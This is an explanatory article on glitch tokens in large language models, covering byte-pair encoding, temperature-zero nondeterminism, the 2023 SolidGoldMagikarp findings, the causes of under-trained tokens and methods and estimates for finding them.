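# Glitch tokens and nondeterminism at temperature zero

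## What are tokens, and what is temperature zero supposed to guarantee?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or single byte, and each has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. A glitch token is one that makes a model fail at a trivial task, such as repeating the token. Temperature controls how random each choice of token is. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Programmers rely on this when they test software that uses a model, because if the output changes, they want to be able to look for the cause in their own code.

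### From text to tokens

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the unfinished sentence "Jack is a boy, Jane is a" as an example, which a model should complete with "girl". Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens and passes their numbers to the model.

Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE), originally a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. Translation systems of the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words, but words outside any such list, such as German compounds, keep appearing in real text. The paper assembled rare words from smaller pieces, chosen by how often they occur in a text. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every pair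 of adjacent symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats.

Their toy corpus contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The first merge joins "e" and "s" into "es", because that pair occurs nine times and no pair is more frequent. The next three merges join "es" and "t" into "est", then "l" and "o" into "lo", which occurs seven times, and then "lo" and "w" into "low". (The full procedure also adds an end-of-word marker, which makes no difference here.) A tokenizer with these four merges can encode "lowest", which is not in the corpus, as two tokens, "low" and "est".

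The designer chooses only the number of merges, and each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary. The merged pieces keep their own entries. In the toy corpus, "es" still has its own number, although it now appears only inside "est". Real vocabularies are far larger. Li and colleagues list 32,000 entries for Meta's Llama 2 models, 50,257 for OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 and just over 100,000 for GPT-4. Land and Bartolo point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) that developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model and on a smaller body of text.

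### From tokens to a choice

A token's number is only a label, like a row number in a table. The model uses it to look up the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned for that token during training. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different positions in the text, so the result at the end of the sentence reflects "boy" and "Jane" as well as the final "a".

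*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes the next step. The layers produce a list of numbers for the last position, called the hidden vector. The model also has a learned output vector for every token in the vocabulary. To score a candidate token, it multiplies the hidden vector by that token's output vector entry by entry and adds up the products (many models also add a fixed correction for each token). The sum is the token's raw score, or logit.

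Suppose a model reduces "Jack is a boy, Jane is a" to the hidden vector (1.0, 0.5), and its vocabulary has three candidates. The output vector for "girl" is (1.5, 1.0), which gives a logit of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. The vector for "woman" is (1.0, 0.0), with a logit of 1.0, and the vector for "child" is (−0.5, 1.0), with a logit of 0.0. A real model does the same with thousands of numbers per vector and tens or hundreds of thousands of candidates.

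Logits can be negative and do not add up to one. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities, and temperature, written T, enters here:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In this formula zᵢ is the logit of candidate i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum below the line runs over all candidates. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so "girl" gets 7.39 / 11.11, or about two thirds. At lower temperatures the same three logits give a more lopsided result:

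| Temperature | "girl" (logit 2.0) | "woman" (logit 1.0) | "child" (logit 0.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The odds between the two leading candidates equal exp(gap / T), where the gap is the difference between their logits. With a gap of 1, "girl" is about 2.7 times as likely as "woman" at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5, and 22,000 times at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, the odds grow without limit for any nonzero gap, however small.

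A temperature of exactly zero would make the formula divide by zero, so software usually treats it as a special instruction to skip random sampling and take the token with the highest logit. This is called greedy decoding. The usual implementations settle exact ties by a fixed rule, typically choosing the lower-numbered token, so in theory no randomness remains in the choice of token.

Greedy decoding chooses the token with the highest logit, however small its lead. If the top two logits are 2.0 and 1.0, it chooses the same token as if they were 2.000 and 1.999, but in the close case a change of just over 0.001 in one logit is enough to change the choice. The logit gap is the difference between the two highest logits at a given step. A token flip is a change in the chosen token caused only by small numerical differences between two runs of the same input.

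Once the model has its token, it appends the token to the text and repeats the process. "Jack is a boy, Jane is a girl" becomes the new input, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again to find what follows "girl". If one run picks "girl" and another picks "woman", every later step works from a different text, so the two answers can diverge permanently. With 50,000 candidates per step, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of twenty tokens.

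Greedy decoding can lower quality, because a model that always picks the most likely next token tends to repeat itself. Temperature zero is also unavailable on reasoning models (models that generate intermediate steps before they answer), which do not support the temperature parameter, according to NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a guide for users of language models.

### What a seed controls, and what it leaves open

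When people call a model's output "deterministic", they may mean that it involves no random sampling, that the program returns the same output for identical input, or that a user who asks twice gets the same answer. In practice, one of these can be true while another is false.

Sampling is the only one of them that involves deliberate chance. Above temperature zero, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose range contains it. In the example at T = 1, a draw below 0.665 selects "girl", a draw between 0.665 and 0.910 selects "woman", and anything higher selects "child". The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, called the seed, so even random-looking output can be repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal give a demonstration with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from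 2019, on an ordinary processor. Both copies sample at temperature 0.8 from the 50 most likely tokens, with the same seed, and should produce identical text.

A seed fixes only the random draws. If the probabilities shift slightly between two runs, the same draw can select a different token. At temperature zero the software makes no draws, so the seed has no effect.

A program is run-to-run deterministic if the same total input always returns exactly the same result. For a server that handles many people at once, the total input includes everybody's requests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, includes a simple test in which code multiplies the same two large matrices on a graphics processor a thousand times, and the results agree to the last bit every time. The article argues that the calculation inside a typical model server is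 also run-to-run deterministic, so it returns identical results when given an identical set of requests.

A user, however, controls only one request in that set. The server processes it in a batch with other users' requests, and the make-up of the batch can change how the arithmetic is rounded and so slightly change the logits. The same request can therefore produce different outputs even when the server's program is deterministic. Greedy decoding does not prevent this, because the logits change before the token is chosen.

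Suppliers are fairly open that identical requests can produce different outputs. Anthropic's *Method*, the entry for the temperature setting in one of the company's software libraries, says results "will not be fully deterministic" even at 0.0. OpenAI offers a seed parameter but promises only a "best effort" at repeatable sampling. It also returns a system fingerprint, a code that identifies its server configuration. If the seed, the other parameters and the fingerprint all match, OpenAI expects outputs to be mostly identical, with a small chance of a difference. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says outputs may change when the fingerprint does, because the company sometimes has to alter model configurations.

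Microsoft documents the same seed and fingerprint but is less optimistic, warning that some variation is "not uncommon" even when both match. In its example, three requests for a story about the beginning of the universe, with seed 42 and all other settings equal, produced three different versions. Two of them contain the sentence "Then, suddenly, a tiny point of light appeared", after which one describes the energy and matter inside the point and the other announces the birth of the universe.

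People who run a model themselves have more control, though not by default. vLLM is a widely used program for serving models, and its *Reproducibility* states that it gives up guaranteed repeatability for speed. For a live server, vLLM offers a mode that makes each result independent of the rest of the batch, but results are repeatable only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM.

### Glitch tokens and the tokens they resemble

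Li and colleagues define a glitch token for a given model as one that makes the model fail at least one of three tasks: repeating the token, spelling it with hyphens between the letters, and stating its length. For "Hello", the right answers are "Hello", "H-e-l-l-o" and 5. The definition is broad enough to include ordinary tokens whose letters the model simply miscounts, as well as tokens that clearly make it malfunction.

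One example concerns Nitrome, a studio that makes video games. When Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about "The Nitrome", with a space, the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered sensibly. When they deleted the space, the tokenizer turned "TheNitrome" into a single token, and the model began to explain curry dishes. The two questions look almost the same to a human reader, but the model received different numbers for them, and it misinterpreted the one for "TheNitrome".

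The suspected cause in such a case is usually an under-trained token, one that rarely or never appeared in the model's training text. Land and Bartolo use this notion, and they say "untrained" only when they have clear evidence that a token never appeared. Authors often use "glitch token" for under-trained tokens too, understandably, since under-training is a main cause of glitches. But "glitch token" describes the model's behaviour rather than the token's training history. A model may fail on a token for some other reason, and it may manage an easy task with a token that rarely appeared in training.

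Chat models use control tokens to mark where one message stops and the next begins, and developers reserve vocabulary entries for them. OpenAI publishes the list for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. Token 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates the header (which names the speaker's role, such as user or assistant) from the content, and 200007 closes the message. These tokens strongly affect the model because its developers trained it to respond to them, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss does not work correctly without the format. Land and Bartolo list special tokens of this kind separately. Some are untrained because developers keep spare entries for later use, but they are normally included on purpose, whereas nobody intended "TheNitrome" to have a function.

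These definitions don't imply that a glitch token should make output unstable. A model could describe "TheNitrome" as a curry in the same words every time, which would be wrong but repeatable. Yet the two researchers who brought glitch tokens to wide attention in 2023 reported that GPT-3 gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero when the prompt contained one. Li and colleagues, who also set the temperature to zero, ran every test five times as a precaution. Since output can vary at temperature zero for ordinary prompts too, the 2023 report leaves open whether a glitch token makes it vary more than an ordinary prompt does.

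## What did the researchers who found glitch tokens in 2023 observe?

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across glitch tokens in January 2023 while working on a method for finding the prompt most likely to make a model produce a chosen text. They were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes both the method and the tokens.

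### Odd strings near the centre

The method adjusts a prompt in small steps. There is nothing halfway between two words, so the search moves through the embeddings instead of the tokens. This works only if tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings. To check that they do, Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the embeddings with k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle. Most of the groups made sense. The pair then looked up the token nearest to each group's centre, expecting a typical member.

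Rumbelow and Watkins kept finding the same few strings, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The first two tokens begin with a space.) These strings rarely belonged to the group whose centre they were nearest to. The researchers first suspected, wrongly, that these tokens' embeddings were unusually close to zero. Many were instead close to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 embeddings in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. In GPT-J, an openly available model with almost the same vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the centroid, while the average token is 1.003 away.

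The pattern did not hold in every model. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), a technical follow-up, reports that in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the same tokens tend to be as far from the centroid as possible. Even in GPT-2 small, where Rumbelow and Watkins considered the pattern confirmed, two of their listed glitch tokens, "inventoryQuantity" and "natureconservancy", are among the twenty tokens farthest from the centroid. OpenAI had not published GPT-3's embeddings, so they could not check the model in which they later saw the strangest behaviour.

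Their third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), traces where the strings came from. " SolidGoldMagikarp", " Adinida" and " Smartstocks" are the names of Reddit users, the last two from a forum whose members post ever-larger whole numbers. Ten tokens come from the computer game Kerbal Space Program, and others from the inner workings of online shops. A reader traced the Japanese word for "thirty-one" to a mobile game that once had a dungeon sponsored by the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins. The first post suggests that such text was used to build the vocabulary but was largely missing from the models' training text.

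### Every token in the vocabulary

Rumbelow and Watkins at first found little about the strings through web searches, so they asked ChatGPT, which could not repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". They then wrote twelve variations of the request "Please can you repeat back the string '...' to me?" ChatGPT had no temperature setting and kept changing, so they instead used davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, with the temperature set to zero.

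Rumbelow and Watkins put all 50,257 tokens into requests of this kind. A program compared each answer with the token, ignoring capitals and quotation marks, and ruled out all but a few thousand. They then grouped the remaining tokens into lists of 50 and asked ChatGPT to repeat each list as accurately as possible. This second test left 374 tokens.

Rumbelow and Watkins classed about 133 of these tokens as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The confused ones are mostly word endings that seldom stand alone. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty", but could easily produce the fragments in other contexts. The weird ones made ChatGPT stall or invent something, or made davinci-instruct-beta give an insulting, sinister or bizarre answer. Rumbelow and Watkins call their definition fuzzy and their search ad hoc, and " Leilan" and "aterasu" appear on both of their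 published lists. More than a year later, Land and Bartolo considered that there was still no reliable method of finding such tokens.

The failures themselves are well supported, because for three other models Rumbelow and Watkins ran a comparison with ordinary text. These models had no training in following instructions, so each prompt contained three examples of correct repetition, followed by the string to repeat. The table gives the number of strings each model repeated correctly:

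| Model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 (21%) | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 (51%) | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 (20%) | 100 | 100 |

GPT-J repeated all of the nonsense strings, which were random letters and digits, so a string's lack of meaning doesn't explain the trouble. A tokenizer typically splits a nonsense string into several common tokens, each of which the model has seen many times, whereas " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single token.

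In an exchange under *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, a reader described a case much like "TheNitrome". ChatGPT repeated the string rawdownload correctly without quotation marks but answered "LL" when the string was inside them, because the tokenizer produced the single glitch token "rawdownload" only when the string was quoted.

### What the model wrote instead

Many of davinci-instruct-beta's answers were evasions, such as "I can't hear you" or "You are not authorized to access this information." In other cases the model substituted a different word, such as "dog" for " DevOnline" and "idiosyncrasy" for " guiIcon". Sometimes the substitute was another glitch token. The model answered "SpaceEngineers" when asked to repeat "EStreamFrame", but it did not repeat "SpaceEngineers" when asked for that string directly.

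It also spelled out letters unrelated to the request, such as "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" for "SpaceEngineers". One wording of the request for " petertodd", probably the username of a cryptocurrency developer, produced a hyphenated line that reads "nothing is fair in this world of madness". Some answers were insults, such as "You're a jerk." in response to the request to repeat "StreamerBot".

The strange answers had a good deal in common. Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15% of many thousands of completions contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that the models could repeat without difficulty. They found no sign of this pattern in GPT-2 or GPT-J. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that an instruction-following GPT-3 model and the base model OpenAI had trained it from reacted to these tokens in correlated ways. The correlation was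 close enough to match several such pairs, which would not have worked if the answers had been mere noise.

### Answers that changed between runs

The pair first encountered nondeterminism with the "StreamerBot" request that had produced "You're a jerk". When they ran it again at temperature zero, the model often replied with an evasion along the lines of "I don't know what you're talking about". Their clearest example is a request to repeat " guiActiveUn". The model answered "You are not a robot" on some runs and "You are a banana" on others, about equally often.

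Only these two examples in the first post's list clearly show different answers to the same prompt. Several other entries show more than one answer, including three spellings for " petertodd" that begin with "nuts" or "nut". But according to a note beside the spelling examples, some came from different wordings of the request and others from repeated runs of one wording, and the note doesn't identify which are which. A different answer to a reworded prompt is not evidence of nondeterminism, because the input has changed. Even small changes to a prompt had large effects. In the comments under the second post, Watkins remarked that swapping single for double quotation marks often changed the completion entirely at temperature zero.

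The first post's summary claims more generally that many of the tokens "reliably break determinism" at temperature zero. The follow-up repeats that many prompts gave varying answers, but doesn't give a number. It says Rumbelow and Watkins rarely ran a prompt more than 15 times. Fifteen runs are plenty to reveal an even split, like the one between the banana and the robot, but they can easily miss rare variation. If a prompt gives a different answer on 5% of independent runs, the chance of seeing only the usual answer in 15 runs is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. A prompt that looked stable in their tests may therefore have varied occasionally.

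### Answers that stayed the same

Some glitch tokens produced the same wrong answer over many regenerations. When these tokens were discovered, ChatGPT reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " Smartstocks" as "Followers". A couple of weeks later it repeated " Smartstocks" as "406", and later still it stalled on that token. OpenAI was changing ChatGPT during this period and appeared to have patched the problem in mid-February, so the answers may have differed between weeks only because the model had changed.

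davinci-instruct-beta turned " Dragonbound" into "Deity" under all twelve wordings of the request, which is a harder test of consistency than repeating one wording. Only one other token passed, and the model's answer for it was just a shortened form of the token's string.

ChatGPT also gave a stable answer to " guiActiveUn", which it repeated as "reception". The same token had split another model's answers evenly between the banana and the robot, so the variation must depend on the model and the prompt as well as the token.

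A reader who examined GPT-2 small proposed a reason why a wrong answer might be so stable. To write a particular token, a model needs a hidden vector that gives that token the highest logit, and the obvious choice is one similar to the token's own output vector. Suppose that output vector is very short, such as (0.1, 0.1), while another token's is (1.5, 1.0). With a hidden vector of (0.1, 0.1), the intended token gets a logit of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 and the other gets 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, so the model would write the other token every time. The reader found real tokens with this problem and predicted that GPT-2 small would write "pioneer" in place of " SolidGoldMagikarp". As predicted, the model could not write the affected tokens, but it did not write the predicted word either.

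### A guess about rounding

Rumbelow and Watkins guess that the answers change because a token that played very little part in training leads the model to give several continuations almost equal logits. Floating-point errors, which arise when a computer rounds the results of its calculations, would then determine which token ranks highest. People with inside knowledge of GPT had told them that such errors were known but rare.

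This fits the " guiActiveUn" example well. Both answers begin with "You are", but one continues with "not" and the other with "a". A single token flip at that word would explain the whole difference. The "StreamerBot" answers differ from the first word.

Rumbelow and Watkins's guess also assumes more than the example requires. Taken literally, their phrase "maximum uncertainty" would mean that a great many candidate tokens had nearly the same logit. That should produce many different answers, but they describe only two for " guiActiveUn". Two candidates with nearly equal logits at a single step are enough to produce that result, and this could happen with an ordinary prompt too. They reported no logits for either example, so the near tie is inferred from the changing answers.

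### The missing comparison

Rumbelow and Watkins did not show that glitch tokens make output less repeatable. That would have required running ordinary prompts equally often on the same service and counting how many gave varying answers, and they report no such test. Their comparison with English words and nonsense strings measured whether three other models repeated the text correctly, not whether the answers varied from run to run. They also began regenerating answers often only after noticing that glitch tokens gave varying ones, so they looked for variation mainly where they already expected it.

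One reader's experiment, described in the comments on the second post, showed that much of the apparent meaning in text-davinci-003's output came from the wording of the request. The reader told the model that a list of glitch tokens was a coded language and asked for a sentence in which its inventor described itself. The model produced a statement by "a powerful being" able to distribute its code across the universe. When the reader sent the same request without the list, the model wrote about "a sentient being" striving to reach its highest potential.

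Readers had seen nondeterminism with ordinary prompts but had no systematic counts of it. One reported that answers to natural prompts also changed consistently at temperature zero, in both OpenAI's web playground and its API, and that the probability of a likely token could shift by about 1% between calls. A shift of that size would not change the choice of "girl" in the Jack and Jane example, but it could reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

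Another reader had seen varying answers from older GPT-3 models the year before, and a third had seen them from a different company's service running another model. These reports are hard to reconcile with the insiders' description of the errors as rare. Ordinary prompts already produced varying answers on the service, so the banana and the robot could have come from a glitch-token effect or an ordinary near tie, and nobody had published the rates needed to determine which.

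## Why do some tokens become glitch tokens, and how common are they?

Glitch tokens arise mainly because developers build the tokenizer on one body of text and train the model on another. A string can occur often enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but be almost absent from the model's training text, which leaves the token under-trained.

### How one file can create a token

Byte-pair encoding counts how often two symbols occur side by side, regardless of how many documents they occur in. *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives several examples of glitch tokens concentrated in a few files. It reports a search of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text in 20,610 files, for glitch tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins had not identified. The token "@#&" appeared in 25 files. In 24 of them it occurred one to four times, in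 censored swear words. The remaining file contained it 3,299 times, in a script for an add-on to the computer game Minecraft. The token "UCHIJ" appeared in only five files, always as part of "UCHIJAAAA", a string from Minecraft crash logs.

GPT-2's vocabulary also has tokens for the garbled characters "ÃÂ" in runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The lengths double because each merge joins two copies of the previous token. All the runs of 16 or more came from one website, where a few old comments contained over 600,000 of these characters. Some tokens, including "EStreamFrame", never occur in OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's training data, so the text used to build the tokenizer must have contained material that the recreation lacks.

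StarCoder2 is a family of models for writing code. Its developers published the tokenizer's training text, so Land and Bartolo could trace its tokens with more certainty. Several long tokens come from a single document that repeats a run-together "Lorem ipsum" string to show how long a Java variable name can be. The token "Ostschwizertütsch" comes from a word-game program that sorts its solutions by Swiss German dialect. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much a single document can add to a pair's count.

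Such tokens can come from early merges as well as the last, rarest ones. *From Where Words Come* (2026) describes a tokenizer trained on source code, with a record of how many software projects contained each merged string. "FHIR", which occurred in only one project, became a token within the first 5,000 of about 32,500 merges. Because rare tokens are closely connected to their sources, *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) uses them to infer whether a particular dataset was part of a tokenizer's training text.

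If the mismatch is the main cause, a model trained on the same text as its tokenizer should have few under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo's counts fit this prediction. They tested the roughly 1,000 most suspicious tokens in GPT-NeoX, which shares a training set with its tokenizer, and confirmed only 10 as under-trained. They confirmed 14 in Pythia, a closely related model, and nearly 180 in OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text.

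GPT-2's tokenizer shows a similar pattern. Land and Bartolo confirmed 49 and 67 under-trained tokens in two sizes of GPT-2, but 103 in Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J, which other developers trained with the same tokenizer. They confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The models also differ in size and training length, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the training text.

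### What happens to an embedding that training misses

A token's embedding starts as a list of small random numbers. Each training step processes a batch of text and adjusts the input embeddings of the tokens in it. A token that isn't in the batch doesn't get this adjustment.

Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights by a tiny fraction at every step. If each step removes one part in 100,000, an embedding that receives no other adjustment shrinks to about 0.7% of its original length after 500,000 steps. Embeddings of common tokens are also subject to decay, but their other training updates offset it. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, however, decay applies only to weights in use, so an untouched embedding stays near its low starting value.

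The output vectors, which the model uses to score candidate tokens, behave differently. Every training step raises the logit of the correct next token and lowers the logits of the others. Training therefore only ever lowers the logits of tokens that are never the correct answer, so their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction.

Some models, including GPT-2, use the same list of numbers for a token's input embedding and its output vector, so their embeddings are called "tied". In those models, the downward pushes on the output vector also move the input embedding. Under-trained tokens therefore need not lie in the same place in every model, which may help explain why Rumbelow and Watkins found them near the centroid in GPT-J but far from it in GPT-2 XL.

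When an under-trained token appears in a prompt, its embedding gives the later layers almost no usable information about the string. According to the position paper *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), developers rarely look for such tokens before release, and flaws in a vocabulary persist through training and deployment.

Rarity may not explain every glitch token, though. The LessWrong catalogue includes ".[", which occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mostly in references on Wikipedia pages. If it really does cause glitches, a lack of training examples cannot be the reason. The post suggests that a token's frequency matters less than how much it helps predict the text that follows, and that GPT-2 learns to largely ignore tokens that help little. This is a guess based on informal experiments.

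### Fragments of longer tokens

A token can also be rare even though its string is common in the training text, because the tokenizer uses it mainly as a step towards a longer token. The tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, for example, forms "rastructure" on the way to "Infrastructure". Whenever the full word appears, the tokenizer completes the last merge and passes the model only the token for "Infrastructure". The model receives the "rastructure" token only in the unusual case where the letters before it do not complete the word.

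Removing a fragment token can damage longer words that are built from it. In *GlitchPatch* (2026), a paper on repairing glitch tokens, Tang, Qi and colleagues deleted the merge rule that produces "rastructure". The tokenizer then split "Infrastructure" into three tokens instead of one, and the model began to fail tests on that word, which it had previously handled correctly.

Like "es" in the earlier toy corpus, such fragments stay in the vocabulary because standard BPE does not distinguish them from tokens that remain frequent, as *Pruned BPE* (2026) points out. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of " includ", which is frequent at first but rarely appears as a token once the vocabulary contains " include", " includes" and " including". The paper identifies such fragments by comparing a token's frequency while the vocabulary is being built with its frequency in the fully tokenized text.

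In the source-code experiment, under-trained tokens that came from many projects were mostly fragments of this kind, such as "verride", "perty" and "urrent". These presumably come from "override", "property" and "current", which are very common words in code. Similarly, " practition" occurs as a GPT-2 token in only 13 OpenWebText files, mainly because of misspellings, line breaks and rare forms such as "practitioning".

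### Broken characters and unreachable entries

Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which represents each character as one to four bytes. The euro sign, for example, consists of the three bytes E2, 82 and AC (in hexadecimal). Many tokenizers merge bytes rather than characters, so they can create a single token from just E2 and 82. That token is only part of a character and has no meaning until another token supplies the missing byte. Land and Bartolo attribute many under-trained tokens of this kind to the same process that leaves word fragments behind.

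Jang, Lee and colleagues study these tokens in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, a paper at the 2025 EMNLP conference. (A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens.) Tang and colleagues cite it among studies showing that some models tolerate, or even benefit from, a different division of the same text into tokens. Incomplete tokens can also lead a model to produce invalid text, if it writes the first part of a character and then continues with something else. The subtitle of *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) calls this possibility unavoidable with byte-level tokenizers.

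UTF-8 uses only 243 of the 256 possible byte values, so a vocabulary with a single-byte token for every value has 13 tokens that never occur in valid UTF-8 text.

Other entries are unreachable because of the tokenizer's configuration. Land and Bartolo test for this by converting a token to text and tokenizing that text again. If a different token comes back, the original is unreachable. In Cohere's Command R and Command R+ models, they found over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens that the developers had added by hand. A user cannot trigger an unreachable token by typing its text, so its main drawback is that it wastes a place in the vocabulary.

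Tokenizers produce some tokens only in certain contexts. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer has the token "$PostalCodesNL", which includes the dollar sign, but it can split the string differently when a space comes before it. Land and Bartolo think this sensitivity made such tokens even rarer in training.

### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Land and Bartolo's method first ranks tokens by how under-trained they appear, using only the model's stored numbers, and then tests the most suspicious ones with prompts. In most models, which have separate input and output embeddings, the ranking uses the length of the input embedding:

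L₂(E_in)ᵢ = ‖E_in,i‖

E_in,i is the input embedding of token i, and the double bars denote its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). With weight decay, the tokens that did not appear in training should have the shortest embeddings.

For models with tied embeddings, they use the direction of the output vectors instead. They start with tokens known to be unused, such as spare entries, and average their output vectors to get a reference vector, u_ref. They then calculate the cosine distance of every other token from this reference:

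C(E_out, u_ref)ᵢ = 1 − (E_out,i · u_ref) / (‖E_out,i‖ ‖u_ref‖)

E_out,i is the token's output vector, and the dot stands for the same multiplication that produces a logit. The result is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Suppose the reference is (−0.9, 0.3). A token with the vector (−0.6, 0.2) points in the same direction, so its distance is 0 and it is highly suspicious. The vector for "girl" in the earlier example, (1.5, 1.0), has a distance of about 1.6.

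Neither formula gives a natural cutoff, so Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, leaving out unreachable tokens and incomplete UTF-8 sequences. They then use three prompts to try to make the model write each candidate. One contains 19 completed examples of the candidate being copied from input to output, followed by one for the model to complete. Another is a question about what the candidate means, and the third repeats the candidate many times in a row. If the model gives the candidate a probability below 1% under all three prompts, they count it as confirmed.

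Land and Bartolo checked their ranking against counts from OLMo's developers of how often each token occurred in training. The ranking closely tracked those counts, including among common tokens. Testing only the top 2% of OLMo's tokens had missed few glitch tokens. When Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on 49,575 tokens instead, the number confirmed rose from 175 to 191.

In most models, the confirmed tokens made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Jamba, a model from AI21, had fewer (6 out of 65,536), and Qwen1.5 32B had more (2,450 out of 151,646, or 1.6%). These figures are conservative because, as Land and Bartolo acknowledge, some tokens that narrowly miss confirmation can still cause errors.

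### An early taxonomy

Li and colleagues classified glitch tokens by appearance in their 2024 paper. They tested seven models with three different tokenizers and found 7,895 glitch tokens, which three of them sorted by hand into five types. The shares varied widely between models:

| Type | Example | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined words | ByPrimaryKey | 8.0% | 2.9% | 20.0% |
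| Letters that form no word | davidjl | 26.1% | 6.3% | 27.4% |
| Symbols only | ?> | 36.4% | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Letters mixed with symbols | \GeneratedValue | 16.9% | 34.8% | 1.9% |
| Contains non-ASCII characters | réalis | 12.6% | 8.4% | 45.6% |

ASCII covers the unaccented English letters, digits and common symbols. The three sorters agreed closely, but the types are little help in identifying causes. For example, "réalis" looks like a fragment of a longer French word, but it is in the last group because it has an accent. A fragment without an accent would be in a different group. The taxonomy is mainly useful as an early record of what the tokens looked like.

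The same study hints that glitch tokens depend on more than training history. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models have the same tokenizer and, according to Li and colleagues, the same training data, yet only about a third of their glitch tokens overlap. If failure depended only on how often a token appeared in training, the two lists should overlap much more.

### Under 1% or nearly 20%?

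Recent estimates are far higher than Land and Bartolo's. Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry in ten models on the same three tasks as Li and colleagues (repeating, spelling and counting characters), and again a single failure was enough. By this definition, the share ranged from 11.86% of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% in Mistral-7B. Their counts also make it possible to calculate the shares under narrower definitions:

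| Model | Fails any test | Fails repeating or spelling | Fails repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2% | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.4% | 10.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.4% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.9% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12.5% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 14.2% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.5% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
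| GLM-4.7 | 13.2% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 15.8% | 12.4% | 8.6% |

Between 15% and 29% of the flagged tokens fail only the counting test. Tang and colleagues argue that these failures mostly reflect problems with particular tokens, because each model counts the characters correctly for at least 80% of its vocabulary. But that does not show that the miscounted tokens are under-trained, since the characters in some strings may be harder to count.

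Removing the counting test therefore narrows the gap, and removing the spelling test narrows it further. But 6.8% to 9.6% of the tokens in each vocabulary still fail at repetition, the task closest to Land and Bartolo's. They confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, or 0.43% of its vocabulary. In Tang and colleagues' repetition test, the share for Llama-3.1-8B, a later version with a vocabulary of the same size, is about 21 times as large.

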